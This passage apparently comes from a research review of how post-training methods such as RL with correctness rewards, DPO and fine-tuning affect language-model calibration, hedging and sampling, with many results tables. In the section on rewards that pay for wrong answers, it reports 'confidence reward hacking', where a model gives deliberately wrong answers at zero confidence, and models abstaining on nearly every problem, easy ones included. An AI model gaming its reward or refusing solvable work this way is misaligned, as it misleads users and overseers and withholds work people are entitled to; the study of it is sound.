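Mittal and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on the MATH problems and tested them on Math-500, a 500-problem sample. They trained the newer Qwen3-4B on a harder collection and tested it on three competition exams. The table shows pass@1 as a percentage. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training.

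| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, Math-500 | Qwen2.5-3B, Math-500 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, no further training | 38.2 | 58.3 | 29.5 | 27.6 | 9.4 |
| Beam search | 44.8 | 69.2 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 6.7 |
| Power sampling, exponent 4 | 46.3 | 65.8 | 27.6 | 24.4 | 6.9 |
| Sharpening reward, best checkpoint | 40.9 | 63.5 | 35.4 | 28.5 | 13.6 |
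| Sharpening reward, last checkpoint | 1.9 | 19.6 | 12.0 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
| Task reward, last checkpoint | 51.5 | 66.9 | 40.9 | 32.2 | 16.6 |

On the easier problems, sharpening alone provided much of the benefit. Beam search even beat the task reward for Qwen2.5-3B, which already solved most of Math-500. On the exams, where the model usually failed, beam search and power sampling did no better than ordinary sampling, while the task reward helped on all three exams. This is roughly what one would expect from questions A and B.

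Part of power sampling's weakness may come from the implementation, though. At an exponent of 1 it should match ordinary sampling, but it scored 22.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 29.5% for ordinary sampling. The exams also have only about 30 problems each, so differences of a few points mean little.

The sharpening reward improved every model at first, but accuracy later collapsed. Mittal and colleagues attribute the collapse to response length. Each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than 1, so the most probable responses tend to be very short. During training, responses shrank and accuracy fell while the sharpening reward kept rising, so the problem was the objective rather than the optimiser. When they computed probabilities over responses of a fixed length, Qwen2.5-3B finished at 60.0% instead of 19.6%, and Llama-3.2-3B at 44.5% instead of 1.9%.

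Stopping early avoids the collapse, but someone has to check accuracy to know when to stop. The "best checkpoint" row therefore depends on some information about correctness.

Milder sharpening gave higher accuracy when Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to match its original distribution raised to a power. The model finished at 35.2% on AIME 2024 with an exponent of 1.25, and at 22.2% with an exponent of 2. With a strong task reward added, it scored between 44% and 46% at exponents of 1, 1.25 and 2, so sharpening made almost no difference once the reward reflected correctness.

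The task reward also raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 45.6% to 66.7%, which would be unlikely if it only concentrated probability on leading answers. On Math-500, however, it barely changed pass@16, and in Li and colleagues' database experiments, GRPO lowered pass@16. Whether training on correctness widens or narrows the set of problems a model can solve seems to depend on the model and the task.

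### Why a reward for accuracy inflates confidence

A model that has only learned to predict text, known as a base model, has a direct incentive to be calibrated. Suppose that, as far as a model can tell, answer A is right 60% of the time on a certain type of question and answer B is right the other 40%. Let p be the probability it gives to A. Text prediction penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, so the average penalty is

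−0.6 × log p − 0.4 × log(1 − p)

If a model's answers are correct 60% of the time, its expected log loss for reporting confidence p is about 0.696 at p = 0.7 and reaches its minimum, about 0.673, at p = 0.6. The best policy is therefore to report the true frequency.

If the reward is instead 1 for a correct answer, the average reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p, where p is the model's probability of answering A. This is highest when p is 1. The KL penalty weakens the push toward certainty but does not remove it. If the reference model starts at the calibrated value of 0.6 and β is 0.1, the odds on A are multiplied by e^2, and the model becomes 92% confident in an answer that is right 60% of the time. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a fundamental conflict between the gradient that raises accuracy and the gradient that reduces calibration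 error.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the calibration argument for base models from single tokens to whole answers. If a model were 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60%, it could lower its prediction loss by shifting probability away from its most probable answer on those questions. Training should find this easy improvement if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. It can do this for "What is the capital of France?" but often can't for a problem that needs many steps of working.

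To measure confidence on open questions, the researchers sampled 50 responses, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share in the largest group. Across more than 650 evaluations of models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, regardless of size. Many tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

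Base models were also poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering mathematics questions, but here they were underconfident rather than overconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, yet it often made up only a modest share of the 50 responses. Some sharpening would have brought the models' confidence closer to their accuracy. Sharpening harms calibration only once confidence already matches how often the most common answer is right.

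### Base models and their tuned versions

The largest reported losses are in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025). The paper uses MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, to compare base models with the instruction-tuned versions their developers released. "Instruction tuning" here means all of post-training.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
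|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy rose or fell by at most three points, while expected calibration error (ECE) rose at least fivefold for every model. Gemma-3-1B does little better than guessing, yet after tuning its confidence exceeds its accuracy by about 66 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% with little change in accuracy. Gemma-3-12B answered 34% correctly after tuning, which leaves a gap of roughly 0.6 between confidence and accuracy, consistent with its measured ECE of 0.597. The calibration error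 thus comes almost entirely from higher confidence rather than lost knowledge.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found smaller effects in the same direction. It tested Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, in two sizes each, on the easier MMLU. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points. ECE rose only from 0.057 to 0.080 for Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.062 to 0.384 for Gemma 3 4B. These ECE figures are not directly comparable with those of Hu and colleagues, because they average over the probabilities of all four options, not just the leading one.

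They also separated the effect of tuning from that of the chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant turns. The figures above come from tuned models that received the same plain prompt as the base models. Adding the chat format raised ECE by another 2.7 points. Most of the miscalibration therefore comes from the weights, but people who use a chatbot get both effects.

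However, a tuned model can evidently be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) measured calibration on 500 requests that models had to sort by purpose, such as setting an alarm. Calibration worsened after tuning in five of eight model pairs and improved in three. Calibration error fell from 0.220 to 0.085 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.173 to 0.066 for Qwen2.5-7B, though tuning had made both far worse calibrated on MMLU-Pro. The base models started with much larger errors on the intent task, which left more room for improvement. The study also measured confidence by the probability of a freely written label instead of a single letter.

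All these comparisons use open models of at most about 72 billion parameters, because outsiders need both the base version and its token probabilities. They provide little evidence about the strongest commercial systems of 2026.

### How much of the damage comes from the preference objective?

The tuned models in these comparisons went through full training pipelines, which usually combine supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training and, increasingly, verifiable rewards. The increase from 0.04 to 0.48 for Gemma-3-27B therefore cannot be attributed to any one of these methods.

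Nakkiran and colleagues examined a series of models based on Mistral-7B, published after each stage of training. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the model with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. This fits their theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as text prediction.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed Tülu 3, an openly documented series based on Llama-3.1-8B, through 22,267 factual questions. They counted wrong answers whose average probability per token was at least 0.95:

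| Stage | Confident errors | Share of all confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% |
| After verifiable rewards | 852 | 13% |

The right-hand column is calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong confident answers. Confident errors rose partly because the model became confident about more questions, but its confidence also became less reliable. By this measure, supervised fine-tuning did about as much harm as DPO. The exact numbers may be unreliable, because elsewhere the paper reports different counts of confident errors (38 and 23) for the same base model on the same two datasets.

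*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) also found that supervised fine-tuning can degrade calibration, even without preference training. The paper countered this with label smoothing, which sets the training target for the reference token slightly below 100% and spreads the remainder over the other tokens. This lowered calibration error for every combination of model and dataset tested, with little loss of accuracy.

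Instruction tuning can also make models worse at choosing at random with stated probabilities. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that instruction tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's average error on this task from 0.20 to 0.54. Further pretraining the base model instead, on trillions of tokens of mostly code, gave an error of 0.17. A Mistral model also got worse with instruction tuning, although its developers describe that tuning as supervised and without reinforcement learning from human feedback.

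*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) provides the most controlled comparison. It starts with one tuned model, Qwen3-4B, and compares three ways of training it further on the same data, which covered seven benchmarks. AUROC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.5, confidence would be useless for telling them apart.

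| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO degrade confidence, but their figures show only that supervised fine-tuning repaired the model's calibration and these two methods did not. Both methods slightly lowered calibration error (ECE), and only DPO lowered AUROC. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so most of the damage may have predated the experiment.

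The repair also has limits. Xie and colleagues took the supervised examples from the same benchmarks they then tested the model on, and included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct. For mathematics and trivia, they used the model's own correct answers as examples. Training on the original GSM8K solutions instead cut accuracy on that benchmark from 92.5% to 83.1%.

A retrieval experiment illustrates why calibration matters in practice. The system looked up documents whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer fell below a set threshold. With the original model, moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. With the repaired model, the share ranged from 2% to 84%, so an operator could choose how much checking the system did.

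The evidence suggests that reward-based training tends to cause overconfidence, that supervised fine-tuning can also cause it, and that the effect of either depends heavily on the data. But rewarding accuracy does not have to worsen calibration. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) modifies GRPO-style training for two mathematics models and reports no loss of calibration, with accuracy equal to or better than GRPO's. Ma and colleagues also match GRPO's accuracy by training confidence and reasoning with separate signals. Soft Preference Learning lowered ECE on multiple-choice questions with little change in accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that standard pipelines degrade calibration because developers generally do not measure it.

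### Averaging the weights from before and after tuning

Hu and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no further training. They mix the weights of the base model with those of the tuned model:

merged weights = (1 − λ) × base weights + λ × tuned weights

Setting λ = 0 gives the base model, and λ = 1 gives the tuned one. The main results use a variant that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, which works about as well. The results for Gemma-3-27B show what the mixture gains and loses. IFEval tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, such as a minimum word count, and the last column covers the hardest problems in MATH.

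| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | MATH, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 49.4% | 0.04 | 20.3% | 24.9% |
| 0.5 | 51.9% | 0.22 | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| 0.8 | 50.6% | 0.31 | 75.6% | 62.2% |
| 0.9 | 49.8% | 0.34 | 77.6% | 63.1% |
| 1 (tuned) | 47.8% | 0.48 | 80.6% | 63.1% |

An equal mixture is more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either parent and has less than half the tuned model's ECE. Hu and colleagues recommend it as a default, but it loses 29 points on IFEval, which is a lot for a model that has to follow users' requests. A λ of 0.9 looks like the better choice here, because it loses 3 points on IFEval and none on MATH, and still removes over a quarter of the calibration error.

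The trade-off is less favorable for some models. At λ = 0.9, Llama-3.1-8B's ECE on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.19 to 0.06, but its IFEval score also fell, from 73.0% to 39.2%. Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 71.4% to 56.8% on IFEval and from 49.0% to 35.8% on the hard MATH problems.

A single merged model can recover some diversity as well as some calibration. Hu and colleagues found Gemma-3-12B mixtures that gave useful and more varied answers on NoveltyBench, a test of open-ended prompts. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of human responses to a question, the best mixture scored 20.4, against 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the tuned one.

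Safety drops sharply even when only a little of the base model is mixed in. On ToxiGen, a hate speech benchmark where higher scores are safer, mixing in 10% of the base model lowered the tuned Gemma-3-12B's score from 86.4 to 58.2 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 82.8 to 58.1. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, stayed within a few points throughout.

Hu and colleagues argue that merging adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model and no mixture is less safe. Their results don't fully support this, since every Qwen2.5-7B mixture scored slightly below the base model on ToxiGen. They also overlook people who would use a merged model in place of the tuned one and expect the same safeguards.

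Merging requires access to both sets of weights, so only the developer of a closed commercial model could apply it to that model. Temperature scaling, the standard alternative, divides the model's scores by a constant fitted on labelled examples. Hu and colleagues object that it needs such examples for each task, cannot raise accuracy and doesn't help with open-ended writing. But it suits cases where the aim is only to get a trustworthy probability for a multiple-choice answer, because it leaves the weights unchanged and so preserves the tuned model's ability to follow instructions and its safety training.

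## Can the same training teach a model to say when it is unsure?

The same training can teach a model to say when it is unsure, at least on questions with checkable answers. If the reward scores the model's stated confidence along with its answer, that confidence can match how often the model is right much more closely, even as training makes the model choose the same answer to a given question almost every time.

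Uncertainty can show in a model's token probabilities, in disagreement between repeated samples, or in its words. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Anyone who saw all three would conclude the model was guessing, but each reply on its own looked like a fact.

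Sharpening damages both token probabilities and disagreement as signals of doubt. If training had raised one of those dates to 99%, repeated attempts would nearly always agree, and the token probabilities would look confident too. A statement of confidence can still be honest after sharpening, because it is part of the reply. A model can put 99% of its probability on the reply "1912, but I'm only 60% sure", and that statement is honest if the model is right on 60% of the questions where it says this. But a model will only learn to add its confidence to the reply if the reward favors doing so.

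### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

The usual verifiable reward gives "I don't know" a score of 0, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, so guessing is better than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

They mainly criticize benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular ones they examined grade answers only as right or wrong, and developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods. In reinforcement learning with a checker, the grade affects training more directly because it is the reward.

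As an alternative, they propose a confidence threshold t, stated in the question. A right answer scores 1, abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1−t). If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model with a 60% chance of being right would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering, so it should abstain. At t = 0.5, the penalty is 1 and the expected score is 0.2, so the same model should answer.

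In the follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how much the grading matters. They gave four commercial models the 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. They then added a consistency check, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty of 1.

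| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. All four would still score worse on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy, but they improve with a penalty of 1 per error.

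Telling the models about the penalty also helped. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt explained the scoring. They would have scored higher by always replying "I don't know". All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

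### From a threshold to a stated confidence

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used threshold scoring as the reward to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems. For each problem, they drew t at random between 0 and 1, put the scoring rule in the prompt, and rewarded the model by that rule.

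The training didn't work. The model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold. It refused too much at t = 0, where a wrong guess has no penalty, and still gave wrong answers at t = 1. Wu and colleagues blame the noise that random thresholds add to training. The size of the penalty may also contribute, since it grows without limit as t approaches 1. At t = 0.99 a wrong answer loses 99 points, so a few such problems could outweigh all the rest and teach the model to refuse in general.

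Their solution was to have the model always answer and state a confidence q. Software can then withhold the answer whenever q is below the user's threshold. To get a reward for q, they average the threshold score over every possible t. The calculation is easiest with an equivalent version of the score that gives 1 for a right answer, t for abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. If the answer is right, thresholds below q contribute q in total, and thresholds above q contribute (1 − q²)/2. If the answer is wrong, only the (1 − q²)/2 remains. Doubling these totals and subtracting 1, which changes no incentive, gives 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. Both cases fit a single formula, where correctness is 1 or 0:

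reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already proposed this reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, calling it RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They drew on forecasting theory, where the squared error of a stated probability, or Brier score, is a standard way to reward honest forecasts.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The average reward depends on the stated confidence as follows:

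| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The model gets the highest average reward by stating its confidence honestly. If an answer has chance p of being right and the model states p, the average reward is p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An alternative answer with a 30% chance would average only 0.09, even with an honest confidence. The reward therefore favours complete sharpening, in which the model always gives the most likely answer, with any remaining doubt stated in words.

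### Accuracy and calibration under RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, with GRPO and no KL penalty. Their first task was a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed zero, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model could answer some questions from the text but had to guess at others. They then tested the models on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

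| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tasks, accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, answer's token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
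| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR lost about one point of accuracy on HotpotQA and cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03. A model that always claimed to be 100% sure and was right 63% of the time would have an ECE of exactly 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. The same pattern holds on the other tasks, where ECE was 0.46 and accuracy was 54%. Training on correctness alone seems to have made the model's stated confidence almost useless.

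On HotpotQA, the token probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, but they were far too high. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning, so the answer's tokens are nearly certain by the time it writes them.

On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR was better calibrated than the alternatives, but its calibration was still poor, with an ECE of 0.21. When the model gave different answers to the same question across several attempts on these tasks, its average stated confidences in those answers often added up to more than 1, which is inconsistent because at most one answer could be right. On HotpotQA, the sums stayed close to 1.

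The results for mathematics were similar. RLCR matched the accuracy of the ordinary reward (72.7% against 72.9%) and lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. A variant that first imitated examples of reasoning about uncertainty lowered ECE further, to 0.08, and also had the best calibration on other tasks. But its accuracy on those tasks was only 43.8%, against 52.5% for the ordinary reward. Damani and colleagues suspect that the imitation stage made the model forget some of what it knew.

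They also checked whether the improvement came from the reward or just from asking the model to discuss its doubts before giving a confidence score. Prompting the ordinary model to do this lowered its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the discussion, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 and wrote less than half as much text as it did with the discussion. Most of the benefit therefore came from the reward.

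Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) later found a somewhat larger loss of accuracy. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, they trained Qwen3-8B with each reward, using three random seeds. RLCR scored 68.2% on mathematics against 70.6% for the correctness reward, and 55.3% against 58.1% on code. When they trained on code and tested on mathematics, the gap grew to about 5 points (51.5% against 56.4%), but when they trained on mathematics and tested on code, it disappeared. Under RLCR's theorem, the best answer and the honest confidence together maximise the reward, but this doesn't guarantee that a finite training run will find them equally quickly.

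Wu and colleagues tested transfer more strictly. They trained a model only on mathematics, then tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on SimpleQA's factual questions. They also tried taking confidence from PPO's critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict the reward. When the reward is correctness, the critic's output estimates the chance of success. Calibration error in this table is a smoothed version of ECE.

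| Model | BeyondAIME accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | SimpleQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 |
| Trained to state confidence | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 |
| Trained on correctness, critic's estimate | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 | 3.1% | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 |

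The small model separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5 did on mathematics. Some of this ability carried over to trivia, and Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge. The SimpleQA figures support a weaker claim. The model's accuracy was 6% and its calibration error was 0.459, which implies an average stated confidence of around 50%. If it had abstained whenever its confidence was below 0.5, it would have chosen correctly between answering and abstaining 54% of the time, compared with 94% if it had always abstained.

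The same method can attach a confidence to each step of a longer answer. Wu and colleagues had the model state one for every step of a mathematical solution, but the training data recorded only whether the final answer was right, so they had to combine the confidences into one number. If they are multiplied, the result can be accurate even when the confidence for a faulty step is not. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, which may be about right for a weak solution even if 80% is far too high for the faulty step. Taking the lowest confidence instead pushes the model to identify the weakest step. This raised AUROC for individual steps from 0.741 to 0.788, with GPT-5 judging which steps were correct. Training on longer factual answers needs another way to check claims, such as a reward based on retrieved documents.

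### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

RLCR depends on the balance between its two reward terms, one for correctness and one for the squared error of the stated confidence. Without the correctness term, a model could get the maximum reward of 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0, while an answer with an honest confidence of 60% would average −0.24.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. If the squared error has weight k, an honest answer with chance p earns

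p − k × p(1 − p)

With k = 1, this is p², which is never negative, so the model never gains from a deliberate error. With k = 2, it becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5, so the model does gain from a deliberate error in that range. A logarithmic penalty on the stated confidence creates the same incentive when p is below about 0.65.

Tan and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards. The table shows accuracy by difficulty on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, and overall accuracy on the easy part of DeepMath, a mathematics dataset.

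| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the weight on honesty cut accuracy most on hard questions, as the formula predicts, and by the end of training the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Some of this behaviour is arguably reasonable, because with k = 2 answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being correct is above 50%, the same incentive as threshold scoring at t = 0.5. But on DeepMath the model abstained on nearly every problem, including easy ones, half of which it could otherwise solve.

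The formula doesn't predict every case. On BigMath, another mathematics dataset, doubling the weight barely changed accuracy even on hard problems, where the model was right only about 32% of the time and the reward clearly favored giving up. Meeting Tan and colleagues' conditions doesn't guarantee good training either. One reward that met them still lowered accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33.1%.

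They also prove that averaging the threshold score over any continuous mixture of thresholds produces a reward without this flaw, as long as the average is finite. Developers can therefore give more weight to cautious users, or to those who want a best guess, without rewarding the model for deliberate errors.

### Confidences that bunch at a few values

A calibrated confidence score is less useful if the model gives the same score for most questions. Fan and colleagues found that stated confidences clustered on the same few values for right and wrong answers. This was already true of the base model, and neither GRPO nor RLCR changed it. On mathematics, RLCR's confidences gave an operator only 15 distinct thresholds for accepting or rejecting answers.

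Part of the cause may be that the model samples its stated confidence as text, like any other words. If the ideal statement is 0.7, a model that alternates between 0.6 and 0.8 has an average squared error 0.01 higher than one that always states 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model toward one fixed number per question. This doesn't explain why so many different questions end up with the same number, but once they do, the reward does little to separate them because it directly scores only the number the model wrote.

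Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, takes the confidence from the model's probabilities instead. They reserve two special tokens, H and L, and define the confidence at a fixed point after the answer as

c = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

Because c varies smoothly with the model's weights, training can calculate exactly how to adjust the weights to reduce the squared error, without sampling a number first. CREDO's target for c combines whether this answer was right with how often the model's other answers to the same question were right. A separate correctness reward continues to train the answers.

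In the only run for which Fan and colleagues break down CREDO's parts, the method scored 75.3% on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.933. RLCR averaged 68.2% over three runs, with an ECE of 0.159 and an AUROC of 0.831. Some of the extra accuracy comes from another part of CREDO, which gives more weight in training to confident mistakes and unexpected successes. Without it, accuracy was about 72%. CREDO also offered 372 confidence thresholds, compared with 15 for RLCR. Among the half of the answers with the highest confidence, 98.6% were correct for CREDO and 95.2% for RLCR.

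Confidence stated in words is visible in the answer, but a user sees CREDO's confidence only if the software displays it. Existing models can get part of CREDO's benefit with less effort. Software can average all the confidence numbers the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the one it wrote. For the GRPO model on mathematics, this raised AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864, which means the averaged number ranks answers better. It lowered ECE only from 0.199 to 0.192, so the number is still far too confident.

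### How often models hedge when they are wrong

Most users don't ask for a confidence score, so they see a model's uncertainty only if it writes "I think" or "might" without prompting. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured this unprompted hedging in five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked 142 factual questions in full and again with a key detail missing, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

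Across both versions, the models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), but the difference was too small to be of much use. Unhedged answers were still wrong 40% of the time, and hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56.

The problem is clearer with the incomplete questions, which a model can answer only by guessing who "this chief" is. The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% on complete questions. Yet they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption about it.

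The study's settings may exaggerate the problem. The system prompt's instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" could have discouraged hedging, and the three reasoning models ran at their lowest reasoning setting. The study also didn't include the strongest commercial models. Results varied considerably even among the five models tested. Gemma 4 31B left 60.8% of its wrong answers unhedged, compared with 80.9% for the older Gemma 3 27B, so the rate is not fixed. But the results are what one would expect from models whose training and benchmarks give no credit for admitting a guess.

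### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

A model might say it is 60% sure a date is 1912, yet answer 1912 every time. This mismatch between its stated confidence and how often it gives the answer is not a problem for a user who wants the date, but it is a fault when the user wants variety, as in simulated survey responses or random names.

*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports an extreme case in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, told to flip a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005, gave heads a probability of 0.678. The model understood such requests. For five of the six common types of distribution tested, it correctly named the type and its parameters at least 90% of the time, but its samples were still far off. Larger untrained models did no better, and the best change to prompting or sampling removed only 19% of the error.

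An ordinary reward can't correct a model that says heads too often when asked to flip a coin, because it scores each reply separately and no single flip is right or wrong. Giving every reply in a GRPO group the same score for how well the group matches the target share of heads doesn't work either. GRPO uses only the differences between each reply's score and the group's average, which would all be zero, so the model would learn nothing.

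Arabi and colleagues therefore give each reply its own reward:

2 × (target probability of its outcome − share of the other replies with that outcome)

If the target for heads is 0.2 and 60% of the other replies are heads, another heads gets a reward of 2 × (0.2 − 0.6) = −0.8, while a tails gets 2 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.8. The reward for each outcome approaches zero as its frequency approaches its target, so training stops changing the model's frequencies once they match the targets, apart from a small bias that depends on the group's size.

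After one to three GPU-hours of training, the model's probability of heads for the 0.005 coin fell from 0.678 to 0.041, still about eight times the correct value. The training also helped with types of distribution that the model had not practised, and it largely preserved the model's general abilities. Direct supervised training on the target probabilities could also match the distributions, but it damaged the model's general abilities.

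The method uses the same reinforcement learning algorithm used to train models on mathematics, with a different reward, but it needs a finite list of outcomes and a target probability for each. A prompt about a biased coin provides these, but a request for a story about a doctor doesn't provide either.

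## What does sharpening do to creative and open-ended work?

Post-training tends to make each story better but stories written for the same prompt more alike. Someone who reads only one story notices the improvement but not the similarity. *Echoes in AI* (2025), which examines 100 continuations that GPT-4 wrote for a short story by Kafka, notes that one model output can seem compelling and novel, but reading many from the same prompt is "a deflating experience".

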